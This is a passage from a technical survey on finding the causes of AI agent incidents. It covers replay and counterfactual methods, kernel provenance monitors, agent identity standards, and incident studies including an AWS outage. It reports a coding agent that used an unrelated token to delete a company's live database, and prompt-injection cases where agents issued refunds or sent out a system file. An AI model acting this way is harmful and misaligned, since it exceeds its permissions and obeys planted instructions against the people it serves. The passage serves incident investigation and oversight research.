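The result of replaying the record depends on how the job works. Some jobs send a delete command without checking the folder first. Others list the folder and delete only what they find, so on the night in question such a job would have found nothing and sent no delete command.

| Treatment of the job | Job deletes without looking | Job looks first | Question answered |
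|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed from the record | file gone | file survives | Would the others' commands from that night have removed the file anyway? |
| Pinned | file survives | file survives | Did the agent's call produce the loss? |
| Left free | file gone | file gone | Would the file have been gone without the agent? |

None of these answers is wrong, but the statement "we re-ran the session without the agent's deletion and the file survived" is hard to interpret on its own. The owner may wrongly conclude that the file would still exist if the agent had behaved properly.

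Replaying the record is the riskiest choice because recorded commands include the other actors' reactions to what the agent did. The job that checked for the file first sent no delete command because the agent had already deleted the file. If an investigator replays the record with the file still present, the replay contains no delete command from that job. This gives the same result as pinning, but the investigator could easily mistake it for a prediction of what the job would have done.

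To let the other actors respond freely in a re-run, you have to restore their state as well as the files. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for training simulated drivers, restores the simulator and each driver's memory, then changes one driver's style and lets the other drivers react. It can do this because every driver is a program the researchers control.

Reusing recorded results is safer for steps before the change than for steps after it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts a group of agents and returns the recorded result for each call to a model or tool until it reaches the step under test, then runs everything live from that step onwards. If a call during the replay doesn't match the record, the replay stops.

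### Redrawing one decision

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* applies the method to sessions of a language-model agent. It keeps the actions before a chosen step as they were, changes something at that step, and lets the agent make all its later decisions again. It has five ways to change a step:

- ask the same model to decide again
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history that the agent sees
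- use a different model from that step onwards

Asking the same model to make one decision again tests how much the outcome depended on that decision. But the model also remakes every later decision, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to refund it because of a malicious instruction in the customer's message, and issues the refund. If the investigator re-runs the session from the lookup, the agent may decide against the refund this time, which would make the lookup seem to matter.

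Shah therefore picks the *latest* step whose measured effect is clearly above zero. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, because redrawing any later step no longer prevents the refund.

The rule can miss a step when two steps fail together. Suppose a run ends badly only if both of its first two steps go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing from step 1 gives a bad outcome with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the effect of step 1 is 0.91. Redrawing only from step 2 gives a bad outcome with probability 0.3, so its effect is 0.7. The rule identifies only step 2. The two effects also add up to 1.61, although the probability of a bad outcome can fall by at most 0.91. For such cases, Shah also computes Shapley values, which should be 0.455 for each step. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

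Those tests used small artificial models in which Shah had set the correct answer in advance. They show that the calculations work, but not how well the method would perform on a real incident.

The method can vary the agent's decisions and what its tools return, but it has no separate way to vary what a person or a scheduled job does. Their behaviour has to be part of the simulated tools, because Shah excludes real tools with side effects. If the simulated file store includes the cleanup job, the file is gone by morning even when the agent is stopped from deleting it. If the store leaves the job out, the file survives whenever the agent is stopped, as if the investigator had also kept the job from running. Whoever writes the simulation therefore chooses how to treat the other actors, perhaps without noticing.

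### Looking for a step that could have saved the run

*CausalFlow*, by Bonagiri and colleagues, tests whether correcting a step could have turned a failure into a success. For each step in a failed session, a language model generates three small corrections. The step's *Causal Responsibility Score* is 1 if at least one of them leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The program then keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

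Across four sets of tasks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed sessions, or 42.7%:

| Tasks | Failed sessions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Short programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Hard web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

However, many of these sessions were never re-run, because when the program could not execute the later steps, a language model predicted their outcomes. According to the main text, only the programming tasks were executed, in which case 354 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions. An appendix also lists the mathematics tasks as executed, which would reduce the number to 181. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand from each of the two browsing sets and judged 90.9% and 86.2% of them correct.

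The score also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a re-run had a 10% chance of success regardless of the correction. Three attempts at one step would then succeed at least once 27% of the time, and in a session of ten steps, at least one step would get a score of 1 about 96% of the time. Even when a correction does cause the success, it shows only that the run could have been saved at that step. The step may be a good place to intervene even if the problem began elsewhere.

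*CausalFlow* can vary only a single agent's steps. If a colleague had changed a file during the session, the method might still find a step where the agent could have noticed the change and recovered. That step would get a score of 1, but the method could not score the colleague's change.

### Re-runs that a model only imagines

Other methods define a cause by what would happen in a re-run but never perform one. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Its system, CHIEF, breaks a log into subtasks, traces how information passed between steps, and then uses a language model to infer which error started the failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent sessions with expert labels, CHIEF identified the right step in 29.31% of sessions from hand-built systems and 52.00% of sessions from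 automatically generated ones.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes several other methods that work this way. The paper on one of them, AgentLocate, states that its judge "does not execute" the alternative run.

Imagined re-runs take little compute and can't damage anything, so they are a sensible way to choose which steps to test. They are much weaker as evidence about a shared system, because a model that reads only the agent's log has no basis for predicting what the cleanup job would have done.

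### When the same re-run can end differently

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single re-run is weak evidence. If a file survives after the investigator removes the agent's deletion, it may have survived for an unrelated reason. Repeating the re-run gives a survival rate, which needs an interval to show its uncertainty. If the file survives in five re-runs out of five, the usual 95% interval for its chance of survival (the Wilson interval, which Shah also uses) still extends from 57% to 100%. If it survives in twenty out of twenty, the interval extends from 84% to 100%.

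The investigator also needs to know how often the outcome changes when the session is re-run with nothing changed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested how an agent's way of speaking affects other agents in a game of deception. The model's answers varied even at its least random setting, so the researchers replayed each moment twice without changing anyone's words and used those replays for comparison. They also kept every response before the first changed speech the same in both versions.

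Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this control into the score. They asked 13 language models to read failed sessions from a simulated online shop and to replace one action by the agent. The score is

(success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after repeating the original action)

with five re-runs for each rate. The second term is a placebo, which removes the successes the agent would have achieved on another try anyway. Before any of this, the researchers re-executed each session up to the chosen step and checked that every result matched the record exactly. On 62 failures that rarely corrected themselves, the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Five of the failures defeated every model.

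This is a much fairer test than *CausalFlow*'s, but it was easier to arrange because the simulated shop is deterministic and only one agent acts in it.

Giving both versions of a run the same random draws also reduces noise. *CounterPlay* uses the same random number for a given driver at a given moment in every version, so differences in luck aren't mistaken for effects of driving style. Shah would like to do the same for language models but notes that it is hard once the two versions have different histories.

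### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

Even perfectly measured rates can lead an investigator to blame the wrong actor. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) gives an example in which one gang boss can order Sonny to kill a police chief, and another can order Turk to do it. Sonny gets the first chance. If ordered, he shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.5. If Sonny shoots, guards rush the chief to safety before Turk can act. If Sonny doesn't shoot, Turk, if ordered, shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. Both bosses give their orders, and Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

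| Probability that the chief dies | Sonny ordered to shoot | Sonny not ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Turk free to act | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Turk pinned at not shooting | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | about 0 |

The order to Sonny caused the death, even though it lowered the probability of death from 0.81 to 0.531 (Turk was the better shot). The order to Turk raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.531 but didn't cause the death, because Turk never fired.

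An agent could be in Sonny's position. Suppose it claims files before deleting them, half its deletions fail, and a reliable cleanup job deletes only unclaimed files. If the agent deletes a file and an investigator re-runs the night many times with and without the agent, the file will be lost more often without it. Judging by those rates alone, the investigator would conclude that the agent had protected the file it deleted.

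Fenton-Glynn solves this by replacing "the outcome would have been absent" in the Halpern–Pearl definition with "the outcome would have been less likely". AC1 and AC3 stay much the same, and AC2 becomes the requirement that, for some setting w of the other variables W,

P(φ | do(X = x, W = w)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w))

where do(...) marks values set by intervention. The left side must stay higher than the right even if any of the remaining variables return to their real values while X = x.

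If we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot, the order to Sonny raises the probability of death from 0 to 0.45, so it passes the test. If we instead suppose that Sonny doesn't shoot, the order to Turk raises the probability from about 0 to 0.81. But that increase disappears once we restore the fact that Turk didn't shoot, so the order to Turk is not a cause. The second clause of the test follows the original Halpern–Pearl version, and Fenton-Glynn thinks the stricter later clause could replace it if necessary.

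*HANSARD*'s pinned effect is a similar comparison based on re-runs. Without pins, a rate from re-runs measures how much an action changed the risk. That helps in deciding whether to keep using the agent, but it can't determine what caused this particular loss.

The result also depends on what replaces the action. In another of Fenton-Glynn's examples, a patient recovers with probability 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Giving two doses instead of none caused the recovery, but giving two instead of one did not. An investigator who replaces an agent's purge with "do nothing" may get a different answer from one who replaces it with "ask the owner first", so investigators should report which alternative they used.

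### Restored copies that agree and are still wrong

Re-running a session with one thing changed works only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce AI Research tested whether it does, using a program that follows fixed steps in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the environment's state at 24 points, restored five copies from each, and let the copies continue. Digital fingerprints confirmed that every restored state was identical to the saved one.

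The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The copies differed from the original run because of how computers produce random numbers. A starting value, called a seed, fixes a long sequence of numbers, and a program takes the next one whenever it needs one. The original run was partway through its sequence when the researchers saved the state, but they did not save its position in the sequence. The copies all started again from the beginning, so their tools failed at the same moments as one another and at different moments from the original. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 cases matched the original run. Rebuilding the state by repeating the earlier steps with the same seed worked equally well.

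An investigator who checked only whether the restored copies agreed with each other would have trusted all of them. Comparing final results would not have helped either, because the program kept retrying failed tools and got the same final grade in every run. Such a difference could matter more in a shared system, where a tool failure that occurs only in the copy may cause the agent to reach a file after the cleanup job instead of before it. The experiment did not involve a language model, so it doesn't show whether these differences would change an agent's decisions.

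In a second environment, the researchers found that restoring copies of the database files could have no effect, because the program kept using databases it already held in memory. No error appeared, and they discovered the problem only by checking the restored contents directly.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard with two requirements:

- **An executed comparison.** Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. A cheaper method is acceptable if researchers have first validated it against such tests.
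- **A replay certificate.** The report should state how often a restored run *with nothing changed* agreed with the original run, or with a separate reference run.

The certificate required depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened on one occasion requires restored runs that match the original step by step, with the same random draws. For a claim about probabilities, the restored runs only have to produce the same spread of outcomes, within a margin chosen in advance.

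Questions of actual causation concern a single occasion, so they call for the stricter certificate. That certificate may be impossible to obtain when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Shah's view that researchers should measure how well a replay matches instead of assuming it.

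According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier replay methods they examined provides a measured certificate. Canale and Soulis, whose work they do not cite, come close with an exact check of every earlier result. The standard is still only a proposal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not run the full experiment they designed, and they say that neither of the measurements in their paper applies the standard.

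### Failures inherited from earlier changes

Removing an action from an agent's conversation history does not undo the action's effects on the system. If an agent damaged a file an hour ago, and an investigator removes the mistake from the conversation but leaves the file damaged, the re-run measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the full effect of the damage, the investigator has to start the re-run from before it happened or restore the file as well.

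Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) as an example of changing the world an agent works in. Agents had to fix 304 bugs in Python projects, arranged in 100 sequences in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. In one condition, the agent started each bug from a repository with correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In the other, it started from a repository containing its own earlier work. Across seven models and three ways of managing the agent's memory, the average success rate was 58.9% with correct earlier fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own.

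The first bug in each sequence serves as a check because there are no earlier fixes to inherit, and success rates on it were almost the same in both conditions. By the third bug, one model, GPT-5.5, succeeded 75.9% of the time when it started from correct earlier fixes and 28.2% of the time when it started from its own.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report that 48% of later failures were due to the inherited state. In the original paper, this is 318 of 663 failures on the second and third bugs. It comes from only one of the three memory settings, while the averages cover all three. Jin and colleagues counted a failure as inherited if the same agent fixed the bug when starting from correct earlier work. That count includes any bug the agent would have fixed on a second try from its own flawed repository, so 48% is probably too high. The difference in average success rates is better evidence,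 because luck should affect both conditions about equally.

When the researchers could trace an inherited failure to a single shared file, the cause was usually something the agent had left out. Such omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one case, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

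Comparing against a run in which the agent did nothing would miss most of these failures, because the other three files would still have lacked their changes. *ChainSWE* detects the problem because it compares against a correct fix instead. The same applies when a person or another agent did the earlier work. An investigator who suspects an incomplete change should re-run the session with the change completed.

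### What a re-run cannot bring back

A changed session soon makes calls that the original never made. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran sessions with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls no longer followed the original path, so the record contained almost nothing to compare them with. If a new call goes to an outside service, the investigator needs to know what the service would have returned at the time. Calling it now returns today's prices, stock levels or permissions, and may also do harm, since repeating a payment request can move real money.

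A person's response is even harder to reproduce. Suppose an agent purged an archived folder when it should have asked the owner first. If the agent asks in the re-run, nobody can supply the answer the owner would have given that night. Asking the owner now is a poor substitute, because the owner knows the folder is gone and may want it back.

If the changed session has the agent ask the owner before deleting a folder, the investigator can run it once for each answer the owner might plausibly have given. If the folder is deleted only when the owner says yes, the investigator can report that the outcome depended on the owner's reply. If a cleanup job would have deleted the folder either way, the investigator can report that asking would not have saved it, even without knowing what the owner would have answered.

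## Tracing effects through processes and files in running systems

A re-run can include only the actors an investigator knows about, and an agent's tool log often omits some of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", which compiles a software project. If the project depends on a malicious package, the package's build script can read the user's private key and change their settings, but the log shows only an ordinary build.

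The operating system's records are more complete because every program must go through the kernel, the system's core, to start another program or open a file. Kernel records can show which child processes an agent started, what its scripts did, and which programs later read a file it wrote. The programs that read the file matter most in a shared system because they may belong to another actor and run long after the agent has finished.

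Security researchers arrange such records in a *provenance graph*. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its links are events, such as a process reading a file. Inam, Chen and colleagues explain in *SoK* that an investigator can follow the links backwards from an outcome to find what may have led to it, or forwards from an action to find what it may have affected.

### Four rules for passing on a marker

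Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a monitor that builds such a graph for agents on Linux. It uses eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Every process and file has a marker, which is 1 if the monitor has linked it to the agent and 0 otherwise. At the start only the agent's own process has a 1. Four rules then pass the marker on:

- **Process to child**: a process started by a marked process inherits the marker, and keeps it if it loads a different program.
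- **Process to file**: a file gets the marker when a marked process writes data to it. Renaming the file does not remove the marker.
- **File to reader**: a process gets the marker when it reads data from a marked file, whoever started that process.
- **Child to parent on exit**: when a marked child process ends, its parent gets the marker.

The exit rule keeps short-lived helper programs connected to whatever started them, even if the monitor recorded no data passing back. Only successful operations count, so a write that the system rejected does not mark anything.

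Cui and colleagues put the rules into one equation:

τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of all markers at step t. The table C⁽ᵗ⁾ describes one event. It has a row and a column for every process and file, with a 1 in the source's row and the destination's column, and 0 everywhere else. In a write, the source is the process and the destination is the file. In a read, the source is the file and the destination is the process. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the list by the table, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or". A process or file therefore has the marker after an event if it already had it, or if it was the event's destination and the source had the marker.

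### The script that read the agent's file

To test the monitor, the researchers had an agent start a task script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then used a standard command to read the renamed file. For comparison, they recorded the same work with Langfuse, a tool that collects the model and tool calls an application reports.

The Langfuse record contained nothing about the monitoring script. Langfuse can follow work from one program to another if each program passes on a shared identifier, but an ordinary file does not carry one. The kernel monitor rebuilt the chain from the agent to its script, the file, the command that read the file, and the monitoring script. It did so in 30 of 30 runs for each combination of two ways of storing the markers and two types of processor.

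The monitor slowed the machines by 0.2 to 3.5% on a workload that ran 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. That is low enough for many organisations to leave it running, which they would have to do because it can only record an incident as it happens.

In the 30 runs, the monitor reliably found a chain the researchers had designed in advance. The researchers did not count false links, so a monitor that also marked many unrelated programs could have scored just as well. The monitor also has no rule for deletions, so if an agent deleted a file, the record would show the agent's process and its earlier writes to the file, but not the deletion.

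### Linking a model's replies to system events

A chain of processes and files does not show what the agent was trying to do. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, add this by capturing the decrypted traffic between an agent and its language model, and connecting each reply to the system events that followed. They use three signals:

- **Descent**: the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
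- **Timing**: the event followed the model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text**: a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model then reads the combined record and describes anything suspicious. In one case study, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The program condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. The slowdown averaged 2.9% over three tasks, with a maximum of 4.9%.

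Zheng and colleagues present the links in *AgentSight* as definitely causal, but they evaluated them only through case studies and did not measure how often a link was wrong. Timing and matching text would be weak evidence in a shared system. If a model's reply mentions a file and a cleanup job deletes that file 200 milliseconds later, both the timing and the text suggest that the agent deleted it. *AgentSight* avoids this mistake by discarding every event that does not come from the agent's process or its descendants, but its record therefore contains nothing about the job, and neither does the agent's tool log. An investigator would need a second record that covers the whole machine.

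Short time windows also miss slower effects. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session reused content from another. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the pairs, because 95.5% of the reuse happened after a longer gap.

### Markers that outlast the data

Cui and colleagues call their links conservative, meaning that they would rather include a false link than miss a true one. The equation shows one consequence. Because each new marker is "the old marker or something else", a 1 can never go back to 0. Suppose an agent writes a file, a person's program replaces the entire contents without reading them, and a report job then reads the file:

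| Event | Agent | File | Person's program | Report job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent writes the file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person's program replaces the contents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report job reads the file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The job read only what the person wrote, but the graph links the job to the agent and not to the person, so a mistake in the report would appear to come from the agent.

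One remedy is a versioned graph, which adds a new node for a file each time the file changes (*vCause*, 2026). The person's version would then be separate from the agent's. But the graph adds a new version whether the person corrected one word or replaced everything, so the investigator still has to find out whether any of the agent's text survived.

The exit rule can add false links too, because a parent may ignore what its child did. Also, if the process that started the child has already ended, Linux assigns the child a new parent, which can be systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit link may then lead to systemd. Under the first rule, every program that systemd started afterwards would inherit the marker.

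The graph can also miss real influence, because it tracks the flow of data, and one actor can affect another by removing data. Suppose an agent empties a settings file, and a service that reads the file falls back on unsafe defaults. The third rule requires a read that returned some data, but the service read zero bytes, so it stays unmarked. Similarly, the cleanup job deleted nothing at 02:05 because of the agent's deletion at 02:00, although no data passed between them.

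### When everything is linked to everything

False links multiply quickly in programs that run for a long time. A kernel record does not show what happens inside a process, so an analyst must treat each output as depending on every earlier input. Researchers call the result *dependency explosion*.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) gives an example in which a user visited 11 websites and read 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the browser downloaded. An administrator who traced the program back to the browser would find 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered it. Choosing the connection nearest in time to when the file was saved would have led the administrator to Google, because the browser had used 21 harmless connections between the malicious one and the save.

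Their solution is to split a long-running process into units, one for each request or event it handles. This is often possible because such programs usually have a main loop, as did all 94 that the researchers examined. In the browser example, splitting reduced the number of links from 354 to 23, which still included the right email and website. But splitting requires changing each program, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists dependency explosion as a recurring problem.

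An agent also works in a loop, but it is harder to split because its language model usually receives the earlier part of the session again at every step, so anything it has read could affect anything it does later. Sardianos and colleagues consider this a worse explosion than the one in ordinary programs. If we assume that each of n steps depended on all the earlier ones, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 links whatever the agent did, which is 4,950 links for a session of 100 steps. *GRADE* (2026) points out that such a graph shows only how long the session was, and that an assumed link looks the same as a measured one. Anyone who builds such a graph should therefore label each link with how it was established.

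Sardianos and colleagues suggest splitting the model's input by source, so that each web page, file or message is one piece, and using text similarity to select the pieces most likely to have influenced an action. They use this selection only to decide what to test, and accept a link between a piece and the action as evidence only after re-running the step without that piece.

### From a chain to a causal model

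A link between two events shows only that one could have influenced the other. According to *ProGQL* (2025), event B depends on event A if A sends data to the process or file from which B sends data, and A began before B ended. To be an actual cause, A must also make a difference to the outcome under some permitted comparison. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, describes its "causal links" as structural relations between records and does not claim that one event brought about another.

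Kernel records can still provide much of what a Halpern–Pearl model needs. In the deletion case, a monitor that covers deletions could supply the following:

| Part of the model | Evidence in kernel records | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent calls delete | the call, and the process that made it | nothing |
| J: the job is on the schedule | the job's process starting at 02:05 | the timetable |
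| AD: the agent's call deletes the file | the call's successful result | nothing |
| JD: the job deletes the file | the failed result of the job's call | nothing, if the monitor keeps failed calls |
| G: the file is gone in the morning | no later event that recreates it | a look at the folder |
| JD = J and not AD | none | the job's code, or a test of it |

The failed call shows that JD was 0, but not every monitor keeps failed calls. Cui and colleagues discard failed operations to avoid false links. Inam and colleagues note that Linux's standard audit system can record failed attempts, while monitors attached to the kernel's security checks cannot do so reliably. If the job lists the folder first and finds nothing to delete, there is no failed call, so the investigator has to rely on the record of the job reading the folder.

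Reducing logs to save storage can also remove this evidence. Inam and colleagues found that filtering out some events and compressing the rest made audit logs about 185 times smaller in their tests. A failed deletion seems like an obvious event to filter out because it changed nothing.

When an effect travels through a file, the records usually don't show how the reading program's output depends on the file's contents. Suppose an agent changes one line in a price list, a billing job reads the list that night, and a customer receives a wrong invoice. The records show that the agent wrote the file before the job read it, but not whether the job used the changed line. An investigator can find out by restoring the old line and rerunning the job on a copy of the system. This requires the file's earlier contents, and Agent-Warden's graph records only that a write took place, not what it changed.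 The chain still helps in planning the test because it identifies the billing job as a program the rerun must include.

### When an agent uses someone else's account

A trace often breaks off where a request leaves the machine. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a tool for investigating attacks, notes that tracing stalls when a process, file or link is missing from the graph. At a remote database or file service, the only remaining connection to the actor may be the account name on the request.

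On a single machine, an investigator can distinguish an agent from a person even when they share an account, because the agent's programs descend from a different process. A remote service usually receives only the credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in, warned the US standards agency NIST that an agent using a person's credentials is indistinguishable from that person in every audit log. An investigator then cannot determine which of them took an unauthorised action. Likewise, if the agent and the cleanup job share a service account, the investigator cannot tell whether to set AD or JD to 1.

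Standards bodies largely agree that agents need their own identities. NIST wrote in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model. Such an identity would also help investigators re-run an agent, since they must first know which version made the change.

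Detailed guidance is still being developed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible NIST project that would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and link its actions to its own identity. The project would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act with limited permissions on someone's behalf. The draft leaves open how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation. It received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments.

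Some products already record agents separately. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID, its service for managing accounts, describes a field called agentType in the audit log:

| Who acted | How the event appears | agentType |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user or program | as a user or program | notAgentic |
| An agent with its own identity | as a program | agenticAppInstance |
| An agent with its own user account | as a user | agentIDuser |

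The log has separate fields for who initiated a change and who performed it. Another field identifies the blueprint, or template, that the agent was created from, so an investigator can look for other agents that might have the same fault. For the former contractor's account, these fields would distinguish the agent's block from the one placed by the staff-records sync.

The labels are easy to miss, however. A program that reads the log through Microsoft's interface receives the value agentIDuser only if its request includes a special header. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules do not recognise the new values. According to a Microsoft FAQ, audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and administrators should look up each account's type separately. The two documents may describe different stages of the product,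 so an organisation should check what its own logs contain before it needs them. Neither the labels nor the lookup helps if an employee gives an agent their own password, because the service then has no agent identity to record.

Unlike a record of identity, a record of delegation shows whom an agent was acting for. PROV, a widely used standard for describing provenance, represents this with a relation called "actedOnBehalfOf", which Sardianos and colleagues include in their graph. For the missing file, such a record might show that the agent was acting for the folder's owner, which matters for accountability. It would not show whether the owner had asked for the deletion, or whether the agent would have deleted the file without being asked.

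## Incidents in which several actors contributed

Investigators of real incidents seldom have both complete system records and a copy of the system they can re-run. Outsiders usually have only what the people and companies involved choose to publish, but a few of these accounts are detailed enough to build a small causal model from.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway,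 the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request that deleted the volume, which held the live data.

Railway published its own account in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree that the agent sent the request with a valid token and that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once. They differ on other points:

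| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains, but every Railway token has full authority | Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account |
| Safeguards | none between the request and the loss | Railway's dashboard delays deletions by 48 hours, but this older interface did not |
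| Backups | they were in the same volume and went with it, and the newest usable copy was three months old | they only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies at another site |

The recovery showed that the data still existed. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane confirmed this (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Each side is partly right about the token. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but those limits restrict where tokens work, not which operations they allow. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which token to choose.

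The deletion can be modelled with five variables:

- **A**: the agent tries to delete the volume.
- **F**: a token is in a file that the agent can read.
- **T**: the token allows the deletion of live volumes.
- **I**: the interface deletes volumes immediately.
- **D**: the data is gone from the running service on Friday afternoon.

The equation is D = A and F and T and I, and all five variables were 1. Changing any of the first four to 0 keeps the data in place, so each is a but-for cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition therefore counts each as a separate cause, without holding any other variable fixed. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", while Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. In the model, all of these are causes, as is PocketOS's own decision to keep the token in a file. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the model gives no reason to rank one above another.

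The verdicts on F and T depend on facts that neither account establishes. If another usable token was in a different file, the agent might have used that one, in which case removing F would not have saved the data. F would then not be a but-for cause, but it would still be a cause under the modified definition, which lets us hold fixed the fact that the other token was not used. The verdict on T depends on which token would have replaced the actual one. The request would have failed with a token limited to the staging environment, but it might have succeeded with one limited to PocketOS's workspace.

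The causes also depend on which outcome is being explained. If the outcome is "rental firms had no booking records on Saturday morning", the slow start to the recovery is another but-for cause. If it is "PocketOS lost its data for good", it has no cause, because AC1 requires the outcome to have happened and this one did not. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still lists the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss". Anyone counting permanent losses from such entries would wrongly include this one.

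### Two automated workers and an empty address record

Ordinary programs can combine to cause an incident in the same way, without an AI agent. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region. It began when the address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became empty.

A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for these records, each listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three workers independently apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

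1. One worker checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, then runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans, and a faster worker applies one of them to every record.
3. The late worker reaches the DynamoDB record and overwrites the newer plan with its old one. It does not repeat its check, which is now out of date.
4. The fast worker runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. These include the old plan that is now in force.
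5. The deletion removes every address from the record, at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October.

The record is empty (E) if the old plan overwrites the newer one (O) and the clean-up deletes the old plan (K). O happens if the late worker's check is out of date when it writes (L), and K happens if the fast worker starts its clean-up (N). The equations are O = L, K = N, and E = O ∧ K.

| Change | O | K | E | What the record would contain |
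|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| L set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the newer plan |
| O set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the newer plan |
| N set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | the old plan |
| K set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | the old plan |

Without the overwriting, the clean-up would have deleted a plan that nobody was using. The record would still have contained addresses, though from an outdated plan, if the clean-up had not run. Each step is therefore a but-for cause, and also a cause under the modified definition.

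AWS runs three workers, and its summary does not describe what the third was doing. Calling the fast worker's clean-up a but-for cause therefore assumes that the third worker would not soon have run the same clean-up. If it would have, the record would have become empty anyway. This would be preemption, and the fast worker's clean-up would be a cause under the modified definition but not a but-for cause.

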